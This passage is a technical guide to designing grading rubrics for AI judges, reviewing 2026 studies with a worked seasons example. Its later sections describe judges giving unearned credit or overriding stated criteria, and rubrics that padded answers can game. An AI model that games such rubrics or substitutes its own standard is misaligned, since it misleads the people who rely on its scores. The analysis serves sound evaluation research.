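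Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of presenting a rubric to a judge. The simplest puts the experts' rubric into one prompt. In the variant that bears most on wording, a language model first expands the rubric with explicit rules, an expert persona and examples of edge cases. The other three judge listed items one at a time, break the rubric into a weighted tree of smaller criteria, or tune the prompt automatically on synthetic answers. Five models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families acted as judges. The measure was the average distance from the experts' marks, adjusted for the length of the scale, so lower is better. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

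| Material | Experts' rubric | Expanded rubric |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.131 |
| Answers about biology | 0.120 | 0.129 |
| Records of AI agents ordering DNA | 0.038 | 0.133 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 |

The other variants did no better overall. Judging items one at a time helped some weaker judges on the biology answers (Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155), but automatic tuning raised GPT-4o's error on the essays from 0.119 to 0.333. Dev and colleagues recommend the single prompt as the default. Their headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single prompt on stronger models with the same kind of prompt on weaker ones, so it mostly shows the benefit of a better judge and is not evidence about wording.

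The study also doesn't support leaving words undefined, because it compares the experts' rubrics, which already describe every possible score, with more elaborate ones. The results for harmful requests suggest that judges follow wording closely. The five judges had errors between 0.098 and 0.146 with the experts' rubric, but four of them had errors of 0.436 or 0.437 with the expanded one. If the judges had ignored the wording, changing it would not have led four of them to almost the same error.

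## Separating criteria: bundled, overlapping and duplicate items

The repairs so far leave the seasons rubric with seven criteria worth 11 points:

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a cause of the seasons | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Says which half of the Earth has summer in December | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains in everyday words any scientific term it uses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
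| Easy to follow | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains that the Earth is tilted, in any words | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| At least five facts | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All facts correct | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **11** | **8** | **9** |

Some of these criteria overlap. "Easy to follow" and the criterion about scientific terms both reward clarity, and an answer that explains the seasons by Earth's tilt has also given a cause. Criteria can be poorly separated in three ways. A criterion can bundle several requirements under a single verdict, repeat another criterion in different words, or contain another, so that any answer meeting the first also meets the second.

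### Several requirements, one verdict

*From Structure to Validity* (2026), which generates rubrics with a language model, defines an atomic criterion as one with exactly one requirement that an answer can fail independently. The draft's original "clear and comprehensive" combined two requirements, so Answer B got no credit for being clear. Aich and colleagues still count a criterion as atomic if its parts have their own points or if it describes several levels of success.

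Judges don't always apply bundled criteria strictly. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the judge tended to credit partial explanations that the human marker had rejected. Reviewers can also fail to notice bundling, because a merged criterion covers more of the task and so looks more relevant than its parts.

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) measured how bundling affects scores, mainly on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 medical conversations with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Many of the criteria give points for "all of the following" or "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split each of these into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them, and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Splitting should raise scores on "all of" criteria, because partial success now earns points, and lower them on "at least one of"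 criteria, because a single success no longer earns all the points. If the judge had only become more lenient, scores would rise on both types.

As predicted, splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores in the affected conversations by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, depending on the answering model and the judge, while splitting the "all of" criteria raised them by 18.9. Across the whole benchmark, the two effects partly cancelled out. Six models lost between 0.6 and 2.9 points each, and their ranking stayed the same. Most scores rose slightly on a second benchmark, MentalHealthBench, where 53% of the "at least one of" criteria are penalties, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. Splitting a penalty reduces the points deducted for a single error. Bundling therefore seems to matter more for judging whether a model reaches a pass mark than for comparing models.

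None of this shows that the split scores are correct. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that "at least one of" may be what a criterion's author intended, but they still advise writing bundled requirements as separate items. That advice is too broad. Suppose the seasons rubric accepted "the southern half", "the Southern Hemisphere" or "countries like Australia". These are three ways to meet one requirement, and splitting them would give Answer B a third of a point for a complete reply. An "all of" criterion can also be better left unsplit. A physician who requires the correct drug at the correct dose may not want to give half the points for the correct drug at ten times the dose.

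A criterion that contains "and" should be checked, but it doesn't always need to be split. Splitting makes sense when an answer could meet one part and fail the other, and such an answer would deserve some of the points. The splitting prompt in *From Structure to Validity* is a reasonable guide in these cases. The new criteria must together cover the old one, and each must be a necessary part of it, which rules out splitting a list of alternatives. A criterion that is valid but not atomic can stay as a heading above its parts, but the judge scores only the parts.

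### Duplicates and mere dependence

Aich and colleagues give two tests for redundant criteria. The additional-signal test checks whether two criteria provide different information about an answer or reward the same property twice. The remove-one test checks whether deleting a criterion makes the rubric evaluate less or only redistributes its points. Their example of failure is an essay rubric with five points each for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and writing that is "easy to understand".

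In the original seasons draft, removing "easy to follow" changes only the points, because "clear and comprehensive" still covers clarity, but removing "clear and comprehensive" loses the check for completeness. The tests therefore give a clear result only after the bundle is split, when "clear" and "easy to follow" turn out to be duplicates and "comprehensive" a separate criterion. This would not have been apparent from the verdicts, because Answer B failed the bundle and passed "easy to follow", which made the two criteria look independent.

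Duplicate criteria lead a judge to deduct points for the same fault more than once. Suppose a judge using the current rubric decides that a text with an unexplained "hemisphere" is not easy for a ten-year-old to follow. Answer A, which has already lost one point for the word, then loses two more, and its total falls from 8 to 6. It loses three points for one unexplained word, while an answer that gets the cause of the seasons wrong loses two. Deleting the "easy to follow" criterion reduces the deduction for the word to one point.

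The criterion "gives a cause of the seasons" can also be removed. It separates an answer with a wrong cause from an answer with none, but that difference isn't worth a point here. Without the two criteria, the rubric has five criteria worth 8 points in total, and Answer B leads 6 to 5.

Criteria can be related without being redundant. A file can be valid JSON and still lack a required key, so "valid JSON" and "has the required keys" are distinct checks, even though one missing bracket may make an answer fail both. The same goes for "the code compiles" and "the code passes its tests". Aich and colleagues explicitly do not count such pairs as redundant.

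This exception conflicts with a common rule for rubric writers. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) told the native speakers writing their rubrics about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic that two criteria must not penalise the same error. Taken literally, the rule would forbid the JSON pair. It makes more sense as a ban on two criteria for the same property, which is how they word it elsewhere in their instructions.

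*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) defends keeping near-duplicate criteria. Its method has a language model write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, then deletes only those that match word for word. It argues that merging similar criteria would require another model judgment, which could be biased, and that a point several roles stress independently may be important. But a rubric writer who wants a property to count three times can give one criterion three times the weight, which leaves the decision visible. Agreement between roles is also weaker evidence of importance if one model plays them all.

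### Why correlated criteria add little

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, a paper from Meta, describe double counting mathematically. Suppose a judge uses a rubric to pick the better of two answers, and each criterion casts a weighted vote. A criterion's signal, $\mu_i$, is how far its vote leans towards the better answer on average. At 0 the vote is a coin toss, and at 1 it is always right. The rest of the vote is noise, and the rubric picks the wrong answer when the combined noise outweighs the combined signal. If every criterion leans the right way and the noise rarely takes extreme values, the probability of a wrong choice has an upper bound:

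$$P(\text{wrong})\le e^{-\Xi/2},\qquad \Xi=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\mu_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j\sigma_{ij}}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance between the noise in criteria $i$ and $j$ (the variance when $i = j$). The aim is to maximise $\Xi$, the squared weighted signal divided by the weighted variance. Overlap increases the denominator because criteria that measure the same thing tend to be wrong together.

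Take three criteria, each with signal 0.3 and variance 1:

| Case | Squared signal | Variance | $\Xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent, equal weights | 0.81 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Two correlate at 0.9, equal weights | 0.81 | 4.8 | 0.17 |
| Same two at half weight | 0.36 | 1.95 | 0.185 |
| One of the two deleted | 0.36 | 2 | 0.18 |

Keeping two near-duplicate criteria at full weight is worse than deleting one. Halving both weights works slightly better than deleting one, because the second criterion still adds a little information, but the gain hardly justifies an extra criterion.

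Correlation also limits the benefit of adding criteria. With the same signal and variance, a hundred criteria that all correlate at 0.3 reach a $\Xi$ of 0.29, slightly more than three independent criteria would.

The bound is too loose to predict errors. At a $\Xi$ of 0.27, it guarantees only that the rubric is wrong less than 87% of the time. By comparison, a criterion with a signal of 0.3 favours the better answer about 65% of the time, and a majority vote of three such independent criteria is wrong in about 28% of cases. $\Xi$ is therefore useful only for comparing versions of a rubric, and only if every criterion tends to favour better answers. A criterion that favours worse answers, as "at least five facts" may well do, reduces the signal.

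### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen and colleagues use this reasoning to justify a procedure called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). A language model reads the task and eight sample answers and proposes a first set of criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model must propose two finer ones. One filter discards proposed criteria that favour the answers of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those of a stronger one, GPT-4o. Others remove a proposed criterion if it contradicts an existing one or if an existing one already covers at least 70% of its meaning. The cycle ends after a set number of rejected proposals, 15 in the main experiments.

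RRD then sets the weights using only the correlations between criteria. The best weights would depend on each criterion's signal, but measuring that requires knowing which answers are better. RRD's weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the criteria's covariance matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. In the example above, this lowers the weights of the correlated pair to about 0.73 each and gives a $\Xi$ of 0.18, the same as deleting one of the two criteria.

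This weighting can treat two criteria as duplicates when they agree only because both track answer quality. Two criteria that each correlate at 0.8 with true quality, with independent noise, would correlate with each other at 0.64. RRD estimates correlations from answers without quality labels, so it would count much of that agreement as overlap.

Shen and colleagues tested RRD on two sets of answer pairs. From JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, they used 350 pairs. The other set, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains about 10,200 pairs on which people had stated a preference. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and acted as judge. The figures show how often it picked the better answer:

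| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| RRD, weights based on correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o judged less accurately with rubrics it wrote from the prompt alone than with no rubric, and on JudgeBench it did worse than guessing. RRD raised its JudgeBench accuracy by 17.7 percentage points over no rubric, but the largest single step, 24 points, came from showing GPT-4o sample answers before it wrote the rubric. Splitting and filtering added about 3 points and reweighting about 3 more, but with 350 pairs these differences could be due to chance. The evidence for RRD itself is better on PPE, where splitting and filtering added 6.5 points and reweighting 2.5.

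Much of the gain on JudgeBench also depended on which models wrote the sample answers. Half came from GPT-4o and half from Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, RRD reached only 62.3%. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, so criteria drawn from Gemini's samples may have given GPT-4o information it lacked, even though the prompt forbids criteria that answer the question directly.

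RRD's scores also worked as training rewards. Training on them raised Qwen3-4B's score on BiGGen Bench, a general test of language models, from 77.9% to 82.8%. With rewards from rubrics written with sample answers but without RRD, the model reached 79.2%. The paper also reports that reward rose by up to 160% during training, but this is weaker evidence because each method measures reward with its own rubric and a percentage gain depends on the starting reward.

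### Is the stronger model's answer the better one?

RRD's first filter assumes that a sound criterion will favour GPT-4o's answers over those of Llama 3 8B. This usually holds when the task is hard and correctness decides which answer is better. It is less reliable when the stronger model has habits that users dislike. Shen and colleagues say people may prefer the weaker model's answer on caution, brevity, properly expressed uncertainty and some refusals. For such tasks, they recommend switching the filter off or checking criteria against several strong models.

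This could happen in the seasons task. If the stronger model writes fluently about "hemispheres" and the weaker one about "the half that leans towards the Sun", the filter could discard the criterion about explaining scientific terms, which is one of the criteria that put Answer B ahead.

The judges in these experiments, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested RRD's weighting, without its splitting or filtering, on rubrics from another generator. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge, RRD's weights raised accuracy on JudgeBench to 77.2%, from 76.2% with equal weights. Across six benchmarks, the gains ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. Weights based on each criterion's importance did better on all six, reaching 78.3% on JudgeBench. Correcting for overlap therefore still seems to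 help a newer judge a little, but this test doesn't show whether RRD's splitting does.

### The cost of splitting

On JudgeBench, RRD increased the average number of criteria per rubric from 7.4 to about 20. If the judge assesses each criterion in a separate call, that nearly triples the number of calls. Putting all the criteria in one call saves money, but *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria are in the same call. The effect may be small, since Mahmoud and colleagues found little difference between separate and combined calls on medical answers.

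The new criteria can also outweigh the old ones. Yang and colleagues give an invented example in which an answer that names the wrong capital of France beats one that says Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. Splitting criteria makes this more likely when every new criterion gets full weight. It can also count a single property more than once, and the overlap filter doesn't catch every repetition.

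One of Shen and colleagues' examples shows both problems. A user asks for an email, as short as possible, that sells website speed optimisation to online shops. The initial rubric has seven criteria, one of which limits the email to 100 words. After RRD, there are 30. They call for an analogy, a case study, statistics, an account of the technology and an outline of the process, and two of them reward a mention of better search rankings. Only one is about brevity, so with equal weights the user's most explicit request falls from a seventh of the score to a thirtieth. An email that met the other 29 criteria could hardly be short.

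This happens partly because RRD splits a criterion when many sample answers meet it, and many answers may meet a criterion because it is basic to the task. Another of the examples is a trick question about how many apples are left today if there are ten today and someone ate one yesterday. RRD added two criteria that reward storytelling to the initial ones about the answer being ten.

In the seasons rubric, both answers meet "explains that the Earth is tilted", which suggests that the rubric needs a finer criterion. Only Answer B would meet "says that the tilt makes the sunlight more direct", and only Answer A would meet "gives the angle of the tilt". Either criterion would separate the answers, but only the one about sunlight helps explain why there are seasons.

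Dividing the original criterion's points among its parts, as Dixit and Hosseini did, at least prevents a criterion from gaining weight just because someone split it. If the two points for the tilt became one for the tilt and one for the direct sunlight, the rubric would still be worth 8 points, and Answer B would lead by 6 to 4. If the second point were for the angle instead of the sunlight, the answers would tie at 5.

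## Criteria the judge cannot check from the text

After the repairs so far, the seasons rubric has five criteria worth 8 points, and Answer B leads Answer A 6 to 5. Two of Answer B's points come from "all facts correct". The criterion is clear, but it doesn't list the facts, so the judge has to supply them from memory. A judge that can correctly explain the seasons denies Answer A the two points. If the judge accepts both explanations as plausible, it gives the points to both answers, and Answer A wins 7 to 6.

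In RIFT's terms, the criterion "all facts correct" is ungrounded rather than vague, though the two faults can be hard to tell apart. Aich and colleagues trained a classifier that often confused them, and when they asked a frontier model to name the planted fault, it never recognised the ungrounded one.

### What the judge is missing

Aich and colleagues describe three kinds of ungrounded criteria: those without an expected answer, those without a bounded procedure, and those without a measuring standard. Criteria about what the writer did, or what readers will do later, cause similar trouble because the evidence is outside the answer being judged.

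| Criterion | What is missing | What the judge would need |
|---|---|---|
| "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices | The expected answer | The 30 totals and a rule for rounding |
| "All links work" | A bounded procedure | Which links to open, with what tool, and how many may fail |
| "The writer consulted a reliable source" | A record of what the writer did | A log of searches and pages opened |
| "Exactly 20 pages" | A measuring standard | The font, margins and paper size |
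| "A child will still remember this next week" | An effect that has not yet occurred | A test of some children next week |

The invoice totals are the easiest case because the rubric's writer could work out the right answers once. Facts about the world are harder because it is unclear when to stop checking. A long report may contain hundreds of claims, and sources may disagree about some of them. Aich and colleagues therefore want such a criterion to specify what to check and how much of it, which sources or tools to use, how to resolve conflicting evidence, and what counts as a pass. One of their examples is a requirement that the restaurants in an answer be "open right now", which depends on the time of day.

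Criteria that look harmless can also omit the expected answer. The seasons rubric gives a point to an answer that "says which half of the Earth has summer in December". An answer that wrongly names the northern half meets this criterion as worded. The judge can penalize the error only under "all facts correct", and only if it can recognize the error without being given the right answer.

### Why the judge returns a verdict anyway

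A judge usually has no way to decline to score a criterion it cannot check. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares AI judges with human annotators on research reports and on the records of coding agents. The annotators were told to flag an item rather than guess if the evidence did not allow a decision, but the prompt for judging the coding records allowed only "success" or "fail".

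With only two replies available, the judge relies on whatever evidence it has. This may be its own memory for a question of fact, but for a question about the writer's conduct it is often only what the answer claims. In the original draft, the words "according to NASA" were enough to earn Answer A the point for consulting a reliable source, while Answer B would have earned nothing even if its writer had spent an hour reading about the Earth's orbit. The criterion thus rewards writers for saying they consulted a source, whether or not they did. Aich and colleagues give a similar example, in which a rubric awards points when an answer merely describes a place as "quiet" or says that it has "fast Wi-Fi".

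The judge's instructions can make this problem worse. The default prompt in Autorubric, the toolkit by Rao and Callison-Burch, allows an answer to meet a criterion implicitly, through context, tone or logical implication. This makes sense for a criterion about politeness, because an answer can be polite without saying so, but for a criterion about consulting sources, it can lead the judge to treat a confident tone as evidence that sources were consulted.

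### Credit that survives deletion

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) directly tested whether credit depends on the content a criterion requires. They call it "vacuous credit" when an answer scores high on a criterion but lacks the required information or action. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires asking where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

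For the test, they took 1,000 answers that had passed during the training of a model, and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed everything that met a particular criterion but left the generic statements. The other, a control, removed generic statements but left the required content. Two judges then scored the original and edited answers. The table shows how many of the criteria credited in the original kept their credit:

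| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The control matters because some verdicts change after any edit. Removing the required content reduced GPT-4o-mini's awards by only 11 percentage points more than the control did, and GPT-5.4-mini's by 25 more. Some awards may have survived because GPT-5.5 left traces of the required content, or because the content was never there and the award was already undeserved. But undeserved awards are also vacuous credit, so the second explanation doesn't excuse the judges. Both judges are small, cheap models, and larger ones might do better.

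Fan and Yoon blame both the rubric and the judge. If the criterion says that the answer "considers the patient's location", an answer that only mentions regional differences arguably meets it, so the rubric is at fault if the judge passes it. If the criterion says that the answer "asks for the patient's location", passing that answer is the judge's error. Rewording the criterion removes the ambiguity, but the judge can still apply it incorrectly.

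Their remedy on the judge's side is to split the verdict. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the available evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three:

$$\rho=\min(u_{\text{satisfaction}},\,u_{\text{coverage}},\,u_{\text{support}})$$

On the criterion about consulting a reliable source, Answer A might score 1 for satisfaction and 1 for coverage because it names NASA, but 0 for support because nothing backs up the mention. It would then earn nothing. This method is weak because the same judge gives all three scores, and a judge that accepts the mention of NASA without evidence may also call the claim supported.

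Fan and Yoon therefore add a check that doesn't rely on the judge. A small reader model answers multiple-choice questions about the required facts using only the answer under review. Fan and Yoon keep only questions that the reader cannot answer from the question and options alone, so a correct reply suggests that the text contains the fact. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, models trained with the full method scored 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than models trained with an ordinary fixed judge. The method also adjusts weights, rewrites criteria and pairs each prompt with an altered version, so the split verdict may account for only part of that gain.

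### Judge errors on checkable criteria

Judges make errors even when they have the evidence they need, and ungrounded criteria add more. To measure the first kind of error, Peng and colleagues collected human-written criteria from four benchmarks and dropped about 6% as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information when the task fixed no source or date. They also dropped duplicates and criteria that combined several independent conditions, then sampled the rest.

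The resulting test has 2,458 items, each with one criterion and one output to check. 1,615 items concern research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and 843 concern coding agents' records, which average about 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every item. They agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often the judge recognises a met criterion and how often it recognises an unmet one. This matters because the coding agents had met 698 of the 843 criteria. A judge that always said "success" would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, the same as guessing. These are some of the results:

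| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges are about as accurate as trained people working alone. They still have an error rate of roughly one in twenty on reports and one in ten on coding records, for criteria that people had already screened. The coding figures are less certain because they include only 145 unmet criteria.

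Peng and colleagues found two main types of error. In one, the judge overlooks part of the requirement. A criterion required a table row to give a study's title, a statistical test and a measure of industry diversification, but Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Another criterion required an agent to read a file before editing it, but Gemini passed an agent that hadn't read the file because it had just created it. In the other type of error, the judge invents a requirement. An answer met a criterion by describing GitHub's filter for code that matches public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed the answer for not calling the filter a necessary safeguard.

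A judge can also apply its own standard of good behaviour instead of the stated requirement. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro approved a reply in English because the user had written in English. Matching the user's language would be reasonable if the rubric hadn't specified one.

The three strongest judges mostly made errors on different items. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding, which suggests that most errors come from the individual judge rather than a hidden defect in the criterion. If several good judges from different developers all misjudge the same criterion, its wording is worth rechecking.

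Asking one judge several times and taking a majority vote can correct only errors that vary from run to run. Most of the benefit came with three to five votes. On about a fifth of the coding items in a smaller sample, GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in most of nine runs, so a majority vote would also be wrong.

Putting several criteria in one call did far more harm for coding records than Mahmoud and colleagues found for medical answers. With five criteria per call, GLM-5.1's balanced accuracy on coding records fell by 35 points, probably because the evidence in a coding record is scattered across a very long text. On research reports, the changes were smaller and mixed.

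### Knowledge that the rubric leaves out

The person who writes a rubric can check some criteria that the judge cannot. In their benchmark on Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, Abdoli and colleagues label each criterion as explicit or implicit. An implicit criterion relies on a native speaker's judgment. For a question about what Iraqis call the 25,000- and 10,000-dinar banknotes in everyday speech, an explicit criterion supplies the expected name for the 25,000-dinar note. An implicit one requires authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing, and leaves the judge to decide what an Iraqi would find natural.

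Native speakers wrote rubrics for 103 questions and graded 302 answers from three models. Five AI judges then applied the same rubrics, without seeing the experts' verdicts. For each judge, Abdoli and colleagues calculated the average distance from the expert's score, in percentage points:

| Judge | Cultural questions | Linguistic questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12.0 | 9.2 |
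| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.4 | 10.6 |

All five judges were 1.8 to 4.8 points further from the experts when the questions were cultural. Abdoli and colleagues attribute this to implicit criteria. Four of the five judges were also too lenient on average.

The explanation is plausible, but the study compares types of question, not types of criterion. Cultural and linguistic rubrics can each contain both types of criterion, and the researchers leave comparing the criteria to future work. Only one expert graded each answer, so if experts disagree with one another more about culture than about grammar, the same gap could appear even with excellent AI judges.

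The benchmark also shows how hard it is to avoid implicit criteria. Its instructions require every criterion to be self-contained, with everything the judge needs, but the criterion about natural phrasing isn't, and it is difficult to see how it could be. No list could include every acceptable phrase, and a judge relying on an incomplete one would reject some good Arabic.

### Repairs, in order of preference

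When a judge cannot check a criterion from the text, the best fix is to keep the criterion and give the judge what it needs to check it. Changing or dropping the criterion makes sense only when that fails.

**The criterion should include the answer.** Abdoli and colleagues tell their writers to use "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" instead of "mentions the capital of Canada". If several answers are right, the criterion lists them all. A criterion about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, for instance, names all three winners and accepts any of them. For a task that extracts email addresses from a text, Aich and colleagues' model rubric lists every address and the accepted variants.

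Two criteria in the seasons rubric need this repair. The rubric then looks like this:

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the southern half of the Earth has summer in December ("Southern Hemisphere" also counts) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains in everyday words any scientific term it uses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains that the Earth is tilted, in any words | 2 | 2 | 2 |
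| At least five facts | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Says that the half leaning towards the Sun has summer because its sunlight is more direct or its days are longer (being nearer to the Sun is not the reason) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **5** | **6** |

The totals are the same as before, but they no longer depend on whether the judge knows any astronomy. The criterion includes longer days because they also help make summer warm. If it named only the angle of the sunlight, the judge would reject a good answer.

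The main risk is that the embedded answer is wrong. If the writer had put "northern" by mistake, every judge would deny both answers the point, and their perfect agreement would make the error harder to notice. An embedded answer can also go out of date, so a criterion that names a prime minister should include a date. And it lets the judge check only the facts it covers. A text could give the right reason for summer, add that the Sun travels round the Earth, and still get both points.

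**Supplying a reference, log or tool** suits answers that are too long or change too often to write into a criterion. For links, the rubric might require the judge to open the first ten in a browser and pass the response if each page supports the sentence that cites it. To check a claim about what the writer did, the judge needs a log. Peng and colleagues' rules for annotators show how to read one. A plan to do something is not evidence of having done it, so the annotator looks at both the agent's command and its result.

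A judge with more material can also overlook more, which may partly explain the lower accuracy on coding records. The judge can tell from a log that a model opened a page, but not that it used the content. Live tools fail if a website is down on the day of grading. Saved copies of the pages make the score repeatable but become outdated over time.

Counting, adding up and testing whether a file opens are better handed to a program than to a judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of replies in 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It identified 70% of the replies labelled as too brief but only 14% of those labelled as too verbose. A program would count the words exactly, although somebody would still have to decide how many are too many. Choosing such a rule is risky because a program applies it literally. It may reject "1,200.00" when the answer key has "1200",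 or pass a link that loads a "not found" page.

A rubric writer can replace a criterion the judge cannot check with an observable requirement. "Exactly 20 pages" can become a word range. "The writer consulted a reliable source" can become "gives a source for each figure, and the source contains that figure", if the judge can open the source. A prediction about what a child will remember next week can become a requirement to compare the tilt with something familiar. As with anchors for vague words, an answer can meet the requirement without having the intended quality. For example, it can include a useless comparison and still get the points. The further the requirement is from the original aim, the more it resembles the surface features that a model can produce without improving its answer.

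**Let the judge answer "cannot assess".** Autorubric offers this verdict and several ways of scoring it. By default it skips the criterion, which removes its points from both the score and the maximum. The alternatives give no points, give partial credit or treat the criterion as failed. (For a criterion with positive points, failing comes to the same as getting no points.) Suppose the judge of the earlier seasons rubric had honestly said that it could not assess "all facts correct" for either answer:

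| Scoring of "cannot assess" | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| No points, or fail | 5/8 = 0.63 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Half the points | 6/8 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

Answer A wins each time, because this was the only criterion that penalized its false explanation. Skipping a criterion can also reward an answer for being hard to check. If the judge abstained on Answer A alone and gave Answer B its two points, Answer A would still lead, by 0.83 to 0.75. Giving no points for an abstention avoids this but lowers an answer's score for a fault in the rubric. Abstentions are therefore more useful for finding criteria that need repair than for scoring answers.

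A rubric writer can't count on the judge to abstain when the text lacks the evidence for a criterion. Under Autorubric's default prompt, the judge should abstain only rarely, in cases such as missing attachments or garbled text, and should not abstain when it can make a reasonable inference. A judge following these instructions will probably still rule on a criterion like "consulted a reliable source." To use abstentions to find ungrounded criteria, the writer would have to change the prompt to require one whenever the decisive evidence is missing.

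**Deleting the criterion** is right when the task never asked for the property, which is why the seasons rubric no longer includes the criterion about consulting a source. Otherwise, deletion is a last resort. Deleting "all facts correct" without a replacement would have the same effect as skipping it for both answers, and Answer A would win by 0.83 to 0.67. If no other repair works, a person can check the property separately, or the score can be published with a note that it excludes the property.

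## Criteria that reward keywords, length and other surface features

The seasons rubric still gives two points for "at least five facts". Any judge can apply this criterion, and on ordinary answers it may do some good, since people who understand a subject usually have more to say about it. But it doesn't require the facts to explain anything. Consider this invented reply:

"The Earth is tilted. The Sun is hot. Snow is cold. Grass is green. Penguins can swim. The southern half of the Earth has summer in December."

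The list scores 6 out of 8. It gets one point for the southern half, one for leaving no scientific term unexplained, since it uses none, two for the tilt and two for its facts. Answer B, which explains the seasons correctly, also scores 6. Answer B would get full marks if it added two sentences, "The Sun is a star" and "The Earth is round".

The number of facts is a surface feature, meaning a property that a writer can increase without improving the answer. Length, technical terms, headings and citations can also be surface features. They get into rubrics because they are easy to check, judges agree about them, and rubric writers often choose them when following the usual advice to replace a vague word with something observable. They also tend to correlate with quality, as long as nobody is trying to increase them.

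### Could a poor answer get full marks?

Qi and colleagues call a rubric hackable if a writer could easily earn full marks with an answer that is low-quality or doesn't do what the user asked. Their example, a rubric for a recommendation request, gives five points for at least ten pros and five for at least ten cons, with no check for relevance or duplication. An answer could get all ten points by padding both lists with duplicates, such as "it's cheap" and "it costs little", without recommending anything.

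Requiring a minimum number of items doesn't make a rubric hackable by itself. Qi and colleagues accept a minimum if other requirements make padding useless, for instance that each item must differ from the rest and address a particular need of the user. They also distinguish hackable rubrics from merely generic ones. A rubric that rewards "a helpful tone" gives nearly every answer the same score, whereas a hackable one can give answers clearly different scores based on the wrong property.

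The original draft of the seasons rubric had two criteria of this kind, "uses the term 'axial tilt'" and "at least five facts". Together they gave four points to Answer A, which was wrong, and none to Answer B. This accounts for four points of Answer A's six-point lead.

The keyword criterion was too loose as well as too strict. The sentence "Seasons have nothing to do with axial tilt" would have met it. Answer A also meets it by using the term, even though it then wrongly explains summer by distance from the Sun. The criterion that counts facts has a similar flaw. Answer A reaches five facts with the 23 degrees, the year-long orbit and the children at the beach, even without counting its false explanation. Answer B has four facts at most, though two of them explain summer.

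People seem to recognise hackable rubrics fairly well. In the April version of RIFT, pairs of annotators gave the same label 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74. GPT-5.2 did much worse when Qi and colleagues gave it the definitions and had it classify 50 rubrics. It didn't correctly identify a single hackable rubric, so its F1, which combines the share of hackable rubrics found with the share of flagged rubrics that were hackable, was zero. Measuring how much several judges agreed when they applied the rubric worked better, with an F1 of 0.40. Hackable rubrics were rare in the April data, so these figures may rest on only a few cases.

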